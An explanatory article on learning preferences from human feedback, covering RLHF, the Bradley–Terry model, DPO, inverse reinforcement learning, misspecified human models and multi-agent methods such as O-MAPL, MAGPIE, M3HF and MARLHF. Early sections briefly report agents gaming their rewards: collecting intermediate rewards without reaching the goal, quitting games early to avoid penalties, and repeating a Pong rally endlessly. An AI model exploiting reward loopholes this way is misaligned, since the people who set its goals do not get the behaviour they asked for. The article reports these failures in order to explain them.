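# Learning preferences from human feedback with several people and AI agents, and the problem of inaccurate human models

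## How does a system learn what people want from their feedback?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from the evidence they give, such as a choice between two answers or a demonstration of a task. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came to wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several kinds of training that developers give a language model after it has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two others, imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Developers use RLHF for the remaining goals, mostly style and other qualities that people recognise but find hard to quantify.

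A system infers people's preferences from their choices and actions, using some assumption about how people choose. What it learns depends on that assumption as well as on the data.

### Rewards, returns and policies

When a household robot loads a dishwasher, the kitchen is in some state at each moment (where the plates are, what the gripper holds), and the robot takes some action. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, such as 1 for placing a plate in the rack, −5 for breaking one, and 0 for everything else. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over an evening, and its return is the total reward. If the robot loads three plates and breaks none, the return is 3. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high average return, largely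 by trial and error.

Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value and a reward two steps away for 0.81, so loading three plates in three consecutive steps gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount factor as the probability that the task continues after the current move.

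A good reward function is hard to write. The one above rewards the robot for repeatedly taking a plate out of the rack and putting it back. Similar failures occur outside toy examples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) lists agents that accumulated intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. A designer can add penalties for such loopholes, but only for the ones they have thought of.

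### Learning from comparisons

A person who cannot write the reward function can often still tell good behaviour from bad. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on this ability. Their evaluators watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them on an absolute scale. Each answer typically took three to five seconds. From 900 answers, which the researchers gave in less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips. It is unclear how to write a reward function for this behaviour, and a person could hardly demonstrate it on the robot's body.

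Turning choices into numbers takes a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which a statistician would recognise as logistic regression on a difference. If trajectory A has return R(A) and trajectory B has return R(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the robot loads three plates in one clip and two in the other, so that the returns are 3 and 2. Then exp(3) is about 20.1, exp(2) is about 7.4, and the evaluator prefers the first clip with probability 20.1/27.5, or 73%. A gap of 2 raises this to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%, while equal returns give a coin toss. Only the gap matters. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Chess ratings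 work in the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of a broader assumption, Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × return). Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a justification for this formula. If we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes the least beyond that fact. The formula remains standard. For example, *PrefO2O* (2026), a method for learning from comparisons of trajectory segments, uses the Bradley–Terry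 version.

The learner uses the formula in reverse, looking for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is called maximum likelihood. Say evaluators saw the same two clips 100 times and chose the first 73 times. A return gap of 0 makes that record very improbable, and so does a gap of 4. The gap that makes it most probable is the logarithm of 73/27, which is 0.99, close to the true gap of 1. With thousands of different pairs, the learner cannot solve for each gap separately. Instead, it adjusts the parameters of a neural network, the reward model, to minimize the sum of −log P(recorded choice). A choice that the model gave a 73% chance adds 0.31 to the sum, and one that it gave only 27% adds 1.31, so wrong predictions influence the parameters most.

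The evaluator compares clips without saying which moments were good or bad. The reward model infers this by fitting one set of step-by-step rewards to the evaluator's choices across many clips. If clips with a broken plate keep losing comparisons, whatever else they contain, the breakage gets a low reward. Step-by-step rewards also let the model score trajectories that no one has compared.

If people choose as the formula says and see everything that happened, then unlimited comparisons determine the return of every trajectory up to an additive constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) present this earlier result in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, then drop the assumption that people see everything. People also depart from the formula by occasionally making mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues found it useful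 to assume that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time. With that assumption, the probability of choosing the better clip is 71% instead of 73% for a gap of 1, and it never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap.

### Training a policy on the learned reward

The second stage of RLHF is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output replacing a hand-written reward. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the two stages ran at the same time. The policy produced new behaviour, people compared samples of it, and the reward model was trained on their answers. In eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent learned something in most of them, but in Qbert it never got past the first level,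 perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

Running the stages together mattered because, when the researchers collected all comparisons at the start of training, the policy later behaved in ways that no evaluator had judged. In Pong, for example, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

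Language models need a guard against the same drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers first train the model on good example answers. They then collect people's choices between pairs of its answers and fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores an answer y to a prompt x. Finally they train the policy π to make the average of

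r(x, y) − η × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

as large as possible. Here π_ref is the model as it stood before this last step, and π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a weight η that the developers choose. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

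Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy without a separate reward model. For any reward function, the best policy under the penalised objective has π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/η). Rearranging this gives the reward of an answer as η × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt, so developers can fit the policy to people's choices in a single step. With η = 1, for example, a policy that doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, relative to π_ref, implies that people prefer the first 80% of the time. Training adjusts the policy to make these implied percentages match the recorded choices. DPO and two-stage RLHF solve the same problem in theory, but Liu, Li and colleagues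 (2026) note in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* that their results can differ in practice, depending on the task and how well the optimisation goes. DPO still assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

### Learning from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's observed behaviour. Ng and Russell first formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the observed behaviour is optimal. Most later work allows for mistakes. A common choice is again Boltzmann rationality, in which the person takes each action in a given state with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected return after that action, if they act well from then on).

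The same inference applies when the person chooses among more options. Jeon and colleagues treat a comparison as a choice between two trajectories and a demonstration as a choice among every trajectory the person could have produced. If a third possible evening, with a return of 0, is added to the earlier pair, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 demonstrates the best of the three with probability 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4 + 1), or 71%. Switching the robot off is also a choice, since the person prefers a halted robot to whatever it was about to do. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this framework to combine demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and shutdowns.

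A demonstration carries more information than a comparison because the person chose it over many alternatives at once, but the learner has to guess what those alternatives were. If the person did not know that the dishwasher had a second rack, the learner cannot tell from a full first rack whether they like the second. Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

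The same action can also fit different goals. A person who loads the dishwasher every evening may want clean plates or only a clear table. The behaviour is the same until the dishwasher breaks. Stacking dirty plates in the sink would then satisfy someone who wants a clear table, but not someone who wants clean plates.

### The human model, and what happens when it is wrong

The evaluators in the earlier example chose the first clip 73 times in 100. If β is 1, their choices imply a return gap of 1. If they are careless and β is 0.1, the gap is 10. If they misread the instructions and marked the worse clip, the gap is −1. These choices fit all three explanations equally well, so the learner can select one only by using a human model, an assumption about how a person's preferences and beliefs produce their choices. IRL needs such a model for the same reason.

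A human model is misspecified when it differs from how people actually choose. Some misspecification is unavoidable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, whereas most IRL algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality. Lang and colleagues state that Boltzmann rationality is false in practice. They keep it as an optimistic assumption and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those they derive from it.

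A wrong model of a person can lead a learner to false conclusions about what they want. Suppose a person halves the value of a reward for each step they have to wait. A robot offers to wipe the table now, which is worth 1 to this person, or to scrub the oven one step later, which is worth 1.8. The delay halves the oven's value to 0.9, so the person picks the table. The learner knows what the table is worth but not the oven, and it assumes a discount factor of 0.9. It therefore infers that 0.9 times the oven's value is less than 1, and wrongly concludes that a clean oven is worth less than 1.11.

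More data will not fix this error. Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and picks the table 52.5% of the time, which matches the gap of 0.1 between 1 and 0.9. A learner with unlimited records of this choice recovers the gap exactly, solves 1 − 0.9x = 0.1, and concludes that x = 1.0 for an oven that is worth 1.8. The next day the robot has time for either the oven or defrosting the freezer, which is worth 1.5, and both jobs would finish at the same time. The person would choose the oven, but the robot defrosts the freezer. This is a mistake whether the person's impatience is a failing that the robot should correct or a taste that it should respect, because neither job involves a longer wait.

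The numbers in this example are invented, but the mismatch is real. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, while most IRL work assumes a constant discount factor per step. They also prove that even a mild error in the assumed factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The comparison formula of Christiano and colleagues has no discounting, so it assumes that evaluators do not care when things happen within a clip. That is probably harmless for clips of a second or two, but it would be riskier for a long task.

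An irrational person can still be perfectly informative if the learner models them correctly. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person departed from rationality with learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality by default. Some departures made the inference harder and some made it easier, but the loss from using the wrong model was much larger than any of these differences. In one case, a short-sighted person in a grid world looks at most four steps ahead and heads for the nearby reward because the better one is out of view. The default learner takes this path as evidence that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one, or better.

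### Several agents and several people

The discussion so far has involved one person and one robot. With more of either, the best policy must be defined more carefully. Standard reinforcement learning treats everyone else as a fixed part of the environment. In a Markov game, several agents act in a shared environment, each with its own reward function, and the next state depends on what all of them do. Littman worked out the case of two players with exactly opposed interests. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* extends this work to general-sum games, in which the players' interests need not be opposed and they may have reason to cooperate.

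In such a game, how well a policy does depends on the other players. Littman trained agents to play a simplified version of soccer on a grid of twenty squares. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning against a random opponent won 99.4% of its games against that opponent, but none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. The policy attacked predictably, and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence. Policies trained for the worst case, which randomize their moves where necessary, still won 35% and 37.5% of their games against challengers trained to beat them.

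Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, though. Suppose two robots have to lift a heavy tray of plates. If both lift, each gets a reward of 3. If only one lifts, the plates slide off and each gets −5. If neither lifts, each gets 0. Both lifting is an equilibrium, but so is both standing still, because a robot that starts to lift alone lowers its reward from 0 to −5.

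People and agents can come together in at least three ways, and each strains the basic method at a different point.

People may teach a team of agents. In the set-up of Liu and colleagues, several language models work on a task together, and a human or AI annotator compares two of the team's complete attempts. Because the label covers the whole team's work, it does not show which agent deserves the credit. An agent's best response to the label also depends on what its teammates are learning at the same time.

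Several people may teach one system. Christiano and colleagues suspected that inconsistency between contractors was one reason their Atari agents sometimes learned less from human answers than from simulated ones. Those contractors were judging the same goal differently, but people can also want different things. If one member of a household wants the plates rinsed first and another considers it a waste of water, neither is mistaken, and a reward model that gives each trajectory a single number cannot record that they disagree. People who know that others are voting too may also choose their answers to influence the result.

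Finally, people and agents may influence one another's behavior. If a person puts the good china away because they saw a robot chip a plate, the robot will misread the empty shelf as a lack of interest in china unless it accounts for its own effect on the person. Researchers model such cases as assistance games, in which the human knows the objective, the assistant does not, and both act to achieve it. Christiano and colleagues describe their own method as a special case in which the human may do nothing except state preferences. When the human can do more, the assistant needs its human model both to interpret what the person has done and to predict what they will do next, so an error in the model affects both.

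## How can a team of AI agents be trained from human judgements?

In a cooperative team, every agent receives the same reward, so no agent can gain at a teammate's expense. Such teams are still hard to train from human judgements because each judgement covers the whole team's work, and the learner has to work out which agent's actions led to it, and at which step. This is the credit assignment problem. It also arises with a single agent, since one judgement covers many steps, but each extra agent adds another possible explanation for the same judgement.

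### A careful robot with a clumsy partner

Suppose one robot rinses the plates and another loads them. Careful rinsing adds 2 to the team's return and a broken plate subtracts 5. In clip A the rinser is careful but the loader breaks a plate, so the return is −3. In clip B the rinser is sloppy and nothing breaks, so the return is 0. The team does better in clip B, and under the Bradley–Terry model an evaluator prefers it 95% of the time. But if a learning algorithm trains both robots to repeat what they did in the preferred clip, the rinser learns to be sloppy.

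More comparisons may correct this. Suppose the loader breaks a plate in 50% of clips, however well its partner rinses. Evaluators comparing a clip of careful rinsing with a clip of sloppy rinsing would then prefer the careful one about 70% of the time. They would prefer it 88% of the time if the loader did the same thing in both clips, so the accidents weaken the evidence about rinsing without reversing it.

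Comparisons of the team's work can lead to a penalty for careful rinsing if the careful rinser always works with the clumsy loader. The comparisons then determine only the combined reward for careful rinsing and a breakage, which is −3. Rewards of 2 for the rinsing and −5 for the breakage fit this total, but so do 0 and −3, or −3 and 0, and the last pair penalises careful rinsing. More comparisons of the same kind cannot show which pair is right. Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, expect such data wherever agents of unequal skill work together, for example when each robot has a human operator and some operators are better than others.

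### Learning a team reward first

The most direct method applies RLHF to the whole team. The reward model takes in the situation and the actions of all the agents, and outputs one number per step. Developers fit it to comparisons of whole-team trajectories, then run a multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm on the learned reward.

This second phase has to divide the credit among the agents. Many algorithms learn a Q-function, which estimates the team's expected return after a joint action, and build it from one smaller function per agent. In the simplest version, Q_team = q₁ + q₂, where q₁ depends only on what the rinser observes and does, and q₂ only on what the loader observes and does. If returns fall whenever the loader is rough, q₂ has to account for the drop, because q₁ does not depend on the loader's actions. Training uses information about the whole team, but afterwards each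 agent can act on its own observations alone.

The division can only be as good as the reward model. Kou and colleagues tested this on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each unit on one side is a separate agent. They fitted four kinds of reward model and ran the same learning algorithm on each. In a battle of eight marines against eight, with low-quality data, the algorithm reached an average return of 5.00 when it trained on the true reward and 0.17 with every one of the four reward models. Because the four architectures differ, the identical scores probably mean that training collapsed. In a battle of ten against eleven, the best of the four models led to a slightly higher return than the true reward, 9.71 compared with 8.92. The two-phase method can therefore work, but it is fragile.

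### O-MAPL: skipping the reward model

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, remove the first phase. Their method learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and the agents never try anything out during training. It uses the fact that a Q-function already contains a reward function. If the team can expect a return of 5 after an action, and the next situation is worth 4 with a discount factor of 0.9, then the action itself must have earned 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. In general,

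r(s, a) = Q_team(s, a) − γ × (average of V_team(s′))

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation and V_team is its value, a kind of soft maximum of Q_team over the available actions. Bui and colleagues put the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula where the reward would normally go. Fitting the formula to the comparisons then yields the Q-function directly.

Training alternates between three updates:

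1. It adjusts the agents' q-functions, and the weights that combine them, to make the recorded choices more probable.
2. It adjusts the value function so that it stays consistent with the new Q-function.
3. It trains each agent to copy the actions in the data, giving each action a weight of exp[(Q_team − V_team)/η]. With η = 1, an action that leaves the team 1 better off than expected counts 2.7 times, and one that leaves it 1 worse off counts 0.37 times.

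The combination of q-functions is deliberately restricted to a weighted sum. Bui and colleagues prove that the fitting problem for the q-functions then has a single peak, so the optimisation cannot get stuck on a lesser one. This guarantee no longer holds if a two-layer neural network combines the q-functions instead.

The copying weight is the same for every agent, so the careful rinser still gets a low weight when its partner drops a plate. This does less harm than it seems to. Bui and colleagues derive a formula for each agent's final policy, assuming that the agents in the data acted independently of one another in each situation. Under that assumption, the loader's accidents lower the weights of careful and sloppy rinsing by the same factor, which cancels when the rinser's probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The factor does not cancel if careful rinsers mostly worked beside clumsy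 loaders.

O-MAPL won more often than a two-phase baseline in each of 19 StarCraft battles. In one battle with twenty units a side, it won 59.8% of its games, compared with 38.7% for the baseline and 39.8% for plain imitation of the preferred trajectories. A simpler version that adds the agents' q-functions with equal weights won 57.0%, so most of the gain in this battle came from dropping the separate reward model rather than from learning how to combine the agents. Results varied by about 20 percentage points around most averages.

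Bui and colleagues state that no human-labelled preference datasets exist for multi-agent learning, so they used two substitutes for human judgements of these battles. One was a script that preferred whichever trajectory came from the better dataset, without looking at what happened in it. The other was GPT-4o, a language model, which received a description of the units' health, positions and actions. O-MAPL did better with GPT-4o's labels in 18 of the 19 battles, possibly because GPT-4o judged the battle itself rather than which dataset it came from. Neither substitute shows how well O-MAPL would learn from a person who misses much of what happens in a crowded battle.

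### Asking about one agent at a time

If a judgement of the whole team doesn't show which agents deserve credit, developers can ask about each agent separately. Kou and colleagues do this in agent-aware direct preference optimisation, which adapts DPO to teams. For each pair of trajectory segments, the learner receives one label for the team and one for each agent, indicating the segment in which that agent did better. A team of five therefore needs five extra labels per pair. An earlier method, DPM, in which GPT-4o ranks the agents against one another at every step, would need 400 per pair for the same team if each segment had twenty steps.

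Kou and colleagues use these labels to train a predictor that scores each agent's conduct in a segment. The scores set how strongly the segment influences each agent's policy. In the example of the two clips, good conduct might score 1 and bad conduct −1. Each agent's weight in the winning clip is proportional to exp(score), so the loader that broke nothing gets 88% and the sloppy rinser gets 12%. Training then moves the loader strongly towards what it did and the rinser only slightly.

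Training pushes policies away from the losing clip. With the same weights, 88% of that push would fall on the careful rinser. Kou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of the scores in the losing clip, so that the clumsy loader takes 88% of the push and the rinser 12%. This pair of clips still moves the rinser a little in the wrong direction. The rinser learns to be careful only from other pairs, in which a careful rinser was on the winning side and had a large weight.

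The method had a higher average return than an algorithm trained on the true reward on 19 of 24 StarCraft datasets, though often by a small margin. This is plausible because the labels for individual agents contain information that a single team reward does not. Reversing the weights raised the average return from 4.78 to 6.85 on one hard battle with low-quality data. The size of this effect is uncertain, because all four averages that Kou and colleagues give for the version without reversal also appear in their test of an unrelated design choice, which suggests a copying error.

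Scripts supplied all the labels. The team label came from the true reward, and each agent's label came from the quality of the policy controlling it. The researchers knew that quality because they had built each team by mixing poor, medium and good policies. An agent with a good policy got the better label even if it performed badly in that segment. The experiments therefore test what a learner can do with reliable labels for each agent, but not whether a person watching the battle could provide them.

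Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, replace the team label with separate judgements for each agent. They argue that judging a whole team overloads people, especially when its members have different roles, and that ranking an attacker against a defender makes little sense. In their method, MAGPIE, each agent has its own evaluator, who compares two segments by that agent's contribution to the team. The learner fits one reward model per agent and trains the team on the sum of their outputs. The method adds a penalty when an agent's evaluator prefers the segment with the lower summed reward.

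Mu and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises this sum is a Nash equilibrium for the true team reward. The proof of a simpler version shows why. The agents take turns, and each changes its policy whenever its evaluator approves the change. If every approved change raises the team's return and there are finitely many policies, the changes must eventually stop, and at that point no agent can raise the return alone.

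This result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that an agent's evaluator prefers a change exactly when it raises the whole team's expected return, but an evaluator who can tell this has already solved the credit assignment problem. Another is that when one agent improves by its evaluator's standard, its teammates never lose more than it gains. The conclusion is also weaker than it may appear, because the two robots that stand still beside the heavy tray are already in equilibrium, and the step-by-step procedure would leave them there.

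With limited data, the guarantee is only approximate. If each reward model is off by at most ε per step, an agent in a team of n could still gain up to 2nε/(1 − γ) by changing only its own policy. For three agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, this bound is 6, where a reward of 1 at every step would total 100. The result also assumes that the learned rewards have the same scale for every agent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent choices by an evaluator produce larger reward gaps, so in practice the sum of learned rewards may favour the agents with the most consistent evaluators.

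MAGPIE came close to a standard algorithm trained on the true reward in three simple simulated tasks and on a simulated production line for mobile phones. In one task, a stationary "speaker" has to tell a moving "listener" which landmark to visit. The evaluators were scripts with a hand-written scoring rule for each role. One rule checked whether the speaker had named the right landmark, and the other checked how precisely the listener went to the landmark named. Anyone who can write such rules could use their sum as a reward. MAGPIE has not been tested on the harder case, in which people recognise good teamwork but cannot write down a rule for it.

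### Telling the agents what to change

A person can also name the agent at fault. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, built a method around spoken or written comments, with at most five rounds of them in the whole of training. Their main test is Overcooked, a game in which three simulated chefs chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad. A round goes as follows:

1. The agents train for a few thousand games, then pause and produce a video of their play.
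2. A person watches it and comments, for example that the red chef should be responsible for the onion.
3. GPT-4o decides which agent each part of the comment concerns and turns it into a reward by filling in a template. Here the template is distance, so the red chef loses reward in proportion to its distance from the onion.
4. The new reward joins the agent's existing ones in a weighted sum, and the weights of older comments shrink.
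5. After the next period of training, the method checks the agents' score on the game's original reward. If the score has risen, the newest comment gains weight, and otherwise it loses weight.

The comment settles most of the credit assignment before learning starts, because it specifies who should do what. It also gives the agent a signal at every step, whereas the game gives reward mainly for a finished salad. In one kitchen and recipe, the full method reached an average return of 102.7, compared with 68.7 without the adjustment in step 5 and 43.1 when people commented only once, at the start. In a separate comparison on the same kitchen and recipe, Wang and colleagues report 164.8 for the full method, which is hard to reconcile with 102.7. Both figures are far above the 27.4 of the ordinary algorithm they built on. Comments also helped in a simulated five-a-side football game, where people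 gave advice such as running into space.

Step 5 is meant to protect the agents from bad advice. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the method measures performance accurately, unhelpful comments can cause only a limited loss, however many there are. They tested this with simulated comments that wrongly said the agents had completed the task and had nothing to improve. The agents ended up performing slightly worse than agents trained with the ordinary algorithm. Advice that sends a chef to the wrong vegetable would be a tougher test, because the simulated comments were useless but hardly misleading.

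People wrote comments in M3HF's main experiments, which is unusual among these methods, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many took part. They also tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, as the commentator. Its advice about improving coordination was vague and brought little benefit, though current models may do better. A more basic limit is that the safeguard needs the true reward. In M3HF, people's comments help the agents pursue a goal that the designers have already written down, so it does not show that a team can learn an unwritten goal from comments.

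### Teams of language models

In September 2026 Liu and colleagues applied preference learning to small teams of language models, which they divide into decentralised and centralised teams. In a decentralised team, each agent works from its own prompt and history and cannot see what the others are writing. In a centralised team, the information from every agent's history is available in one place. In the experiments, the centralised team was a single larger model that wrote both agents' parts.

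In each round of training, an annotator compares pairs of attempts and picks the better one in each pair. One attempt comes from the team in training and the other from a comparator, which may be a copy of the same team, an earlier version of it or a different model. In the experiments, each round produced 20 pairs, and Liu and colleagues kept the four whose winning attempts had the highest true return. In later rounds, they also reused older pairs with a lower weight. They then trained the team in one of two ways.

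MARLHF has two phases. A reward model first learns to score joint attempts, and the team then makes four attempts at each task. If their predicted returns are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 1, so training makes the first attempt more likely and the last two less likely. Both agents receive the same signal. MADPO extends DPO and has only one phase. It raises the probability of the whole winning attempt relative to the losing one, which does the same for each agent's part because the agents write independently. Neither method identifies which agent deserved the credit, so any one comparison reinforces a careless agent on a winning team as much as a careful one. Only varied data can correct this.

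Each of the four kinds of task involved two agents. In the first, one agent wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the other wrote a longer one. In the second, one wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main program that was supposed to use it. In the third, the agents divided the calls to software tools that a request required. In the fourth, one planned the transport and accommodation for a trip and the other planned the meals and sights. The table gives the average results as percentages.

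| Training | Summary score | Code tests passed | Correct tool calls | Plausible travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One larger model, untrained | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| Two separate agents, untrained | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Two separate agents, true reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| MARLHF, decentralised team and comparator | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| MARLHF, centralised team and comparator | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
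| MARLHF, decentralised team, centralised comparator | 56.4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 62.4 |
| MADPO, decentralised team and comparator | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| MADPO, centralised team and comparator | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
| MADPO, decentralised team, centralised comparator | 74.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 |

Preference learning with MARLHF improved the decentralised team on all four tasks, and on summaries it came close to the result with the true reward. But one larger, untrained model was better at tool calls than the trained pair (47.5% against 22.7%) and about equal at travel plans, though it made more than twice as many calls as each agent in the pair. Small differences in the table mean little, because the test sets for code and travel had only 16 and 22 problems.

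The choice of learning algorithm mattered more with a learned reward than with the true one. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate future returns. With the true reward, the better of two such methods achieved 84.3% on travel plans, the highest figure in the study. With a learned reward, it achieved 37.5%, compared with 70.5% for the simpler method that compares four attempts. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the critic, which is trained on the reward model's errors and adds its own.

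More data did not always help either. When the researchers collected all the comparisons before training, one agent in the programming team ended up doing everything while the other stayed idle, no matter how many comparisons they added. The untrained models hardly ever cooperated, so the data contained few examples of cooperation for an evaluator to prefer. Collecting new comparisons as the team improved raised the share of code tests passed from 46.4% to 59.7%. It is even harder to determine which comparisons a dataset must contain when the agents' interests conflict.

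### Why a better-informed comparator taught so little

Both training methods did worse on all four tasks when the decentralised team learned from a centralised comparator's examples, even though that comparator can coordinate both parts of an attempt and so should produce better ones. The programming team fell from 50.0% before training to 20.3% or less afterwards.

Liu and colleagues explain this by what the agents can reproduce. Suppose a user asks for the weather in four cities. A coordinator that writes both agents' calls can give any two cities to one agent and the rest to the other, so it always covers all four. If the coordinator varied its choices and two separate agents learn to copy it, each picks two cities without knowing which two the other has picked. There are six possible pairs, so the agents cover all four cities only one time in six. They would do better with a fixed division,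 but the coordinator's successful attempts don't favor any one division.

The centralised comparator was also a larger model, and a larger comparator can lower the score even when it is decentralised. With a decentralised comparator four times the size of the agents, the MARLHF summary score fell from 86.3% to 66.5%, probably because the small agents could not write what the larger ones wrote. Size does not explain the whole drop on the programming task, where MARLHF scored 48.8% with a decentralised comparator twice the agents' size and 20.3% with a centralised comparator of similar size. On travel plans, the centralised comparator gave the higher score, so these results do not fully separate the effect of size from that of centralisation.

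MARLHF generally lost more than MADPO from the mismatch, except on the programming task, where both lost about 40 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that MARLHF's two phases amplify the error. Its reward model learns from a coordinator's attempts, then scores attempts of a kind that only separate agents produce. However, a strong comparator is not always harmful. MADPO improved on three of the four tasks when the comparator was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much more capable model, working under the same decentralised conditions as the agents.

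All the annotators in these experiments were scripts that had access to the true reward and never made a mistake. For summaries, the true reward depended on features such as whether the second summary was 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the first, how much vocabulary the two shared and whether they contained transition words, so a score of 86.3% does not mean that a reader would like the result. Liu and colleagues also used the exact returns, which people could not have provided, to select which four pairs to keep. They note that, without the true reward, developers would have to select pairs with a learned reward model or some other substitute.

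Training from a single label can be harder with a larger team. When Liu and colleagues used three agents instead of two, MARLHF's score fell from 22.7% to 18.4% on tool calls but rose slightly on travel plans. They attribute the drop to longer inputs for the reward model and harder credit assignment. They consider it impractical to collect a judgement for every agent or every turn. Kou and colleagues and Mu and colleagues depend on judgements of individual agents, but their scripts produced these automatically and without error. A person would need time to make each judgement and might be wrong about what the agent had done.

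## What data reveal objectives that conflict?

When agents serve principals who want different things, a learner has no team reward to recover, and a policy that suits one player may harm another. Researchers therefore usually look for a Nash equilibrium. A learner can recognise one only if it knows what each player would get if that player alone acted differently. Skilled players rarely do so, so records of their play may lack this information.

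### Two robots and one charger

Suppose two neighbours each own a cleaning robot, and the robots share a charger in the hallway. Each robot can arrive early or late. If both arrive at the same time, they split the charge and each gets a reward of 0.5. If they arrive at different times, one robot takes the whole charge and gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. On some chargers the early robot keeps its place, and on others the late robot pushes it off. The table gives the rewards of robot 1 and robot 2, in that order.

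| | Both early | Only robot 1 early | Only robot 2 early | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early robot keeps its place | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Late robot pushes it off | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

At the first kind of charger, arriving early earns a robot 0.5 more than arriving late, whatever the other robot does, so the only equilibrium is for both to arrive early. At the other kind, the only equilibrium is for both to arrive late.

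Now suppose the dataset covers only evenings when the robots arrived together. Each owner compares "both early" with "both late", which are equally good for them, so under the Bradley–Terry model they pick each half the time. They would do the same with either charger. The dataset contains the equilibrium, but the learner cannot identify which of the two outcomes it is, however many comparisons the owners make.

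Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a game with this structure to prove that data on an equilibrium alone are not enough to find it. They measure a policy's error by its Nash gap, the total that the players could gain if each in turn changed its own policy while the others kept theirs:

Nash gap(π) = sum over players i of [V_i(best response to the others) − V_i(π)]

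Here V_i is player i's expected return. The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If both robots arrive late at a charger that favours early arrival, each could raise its reward from 0.5 to 1, so the gap is 1.

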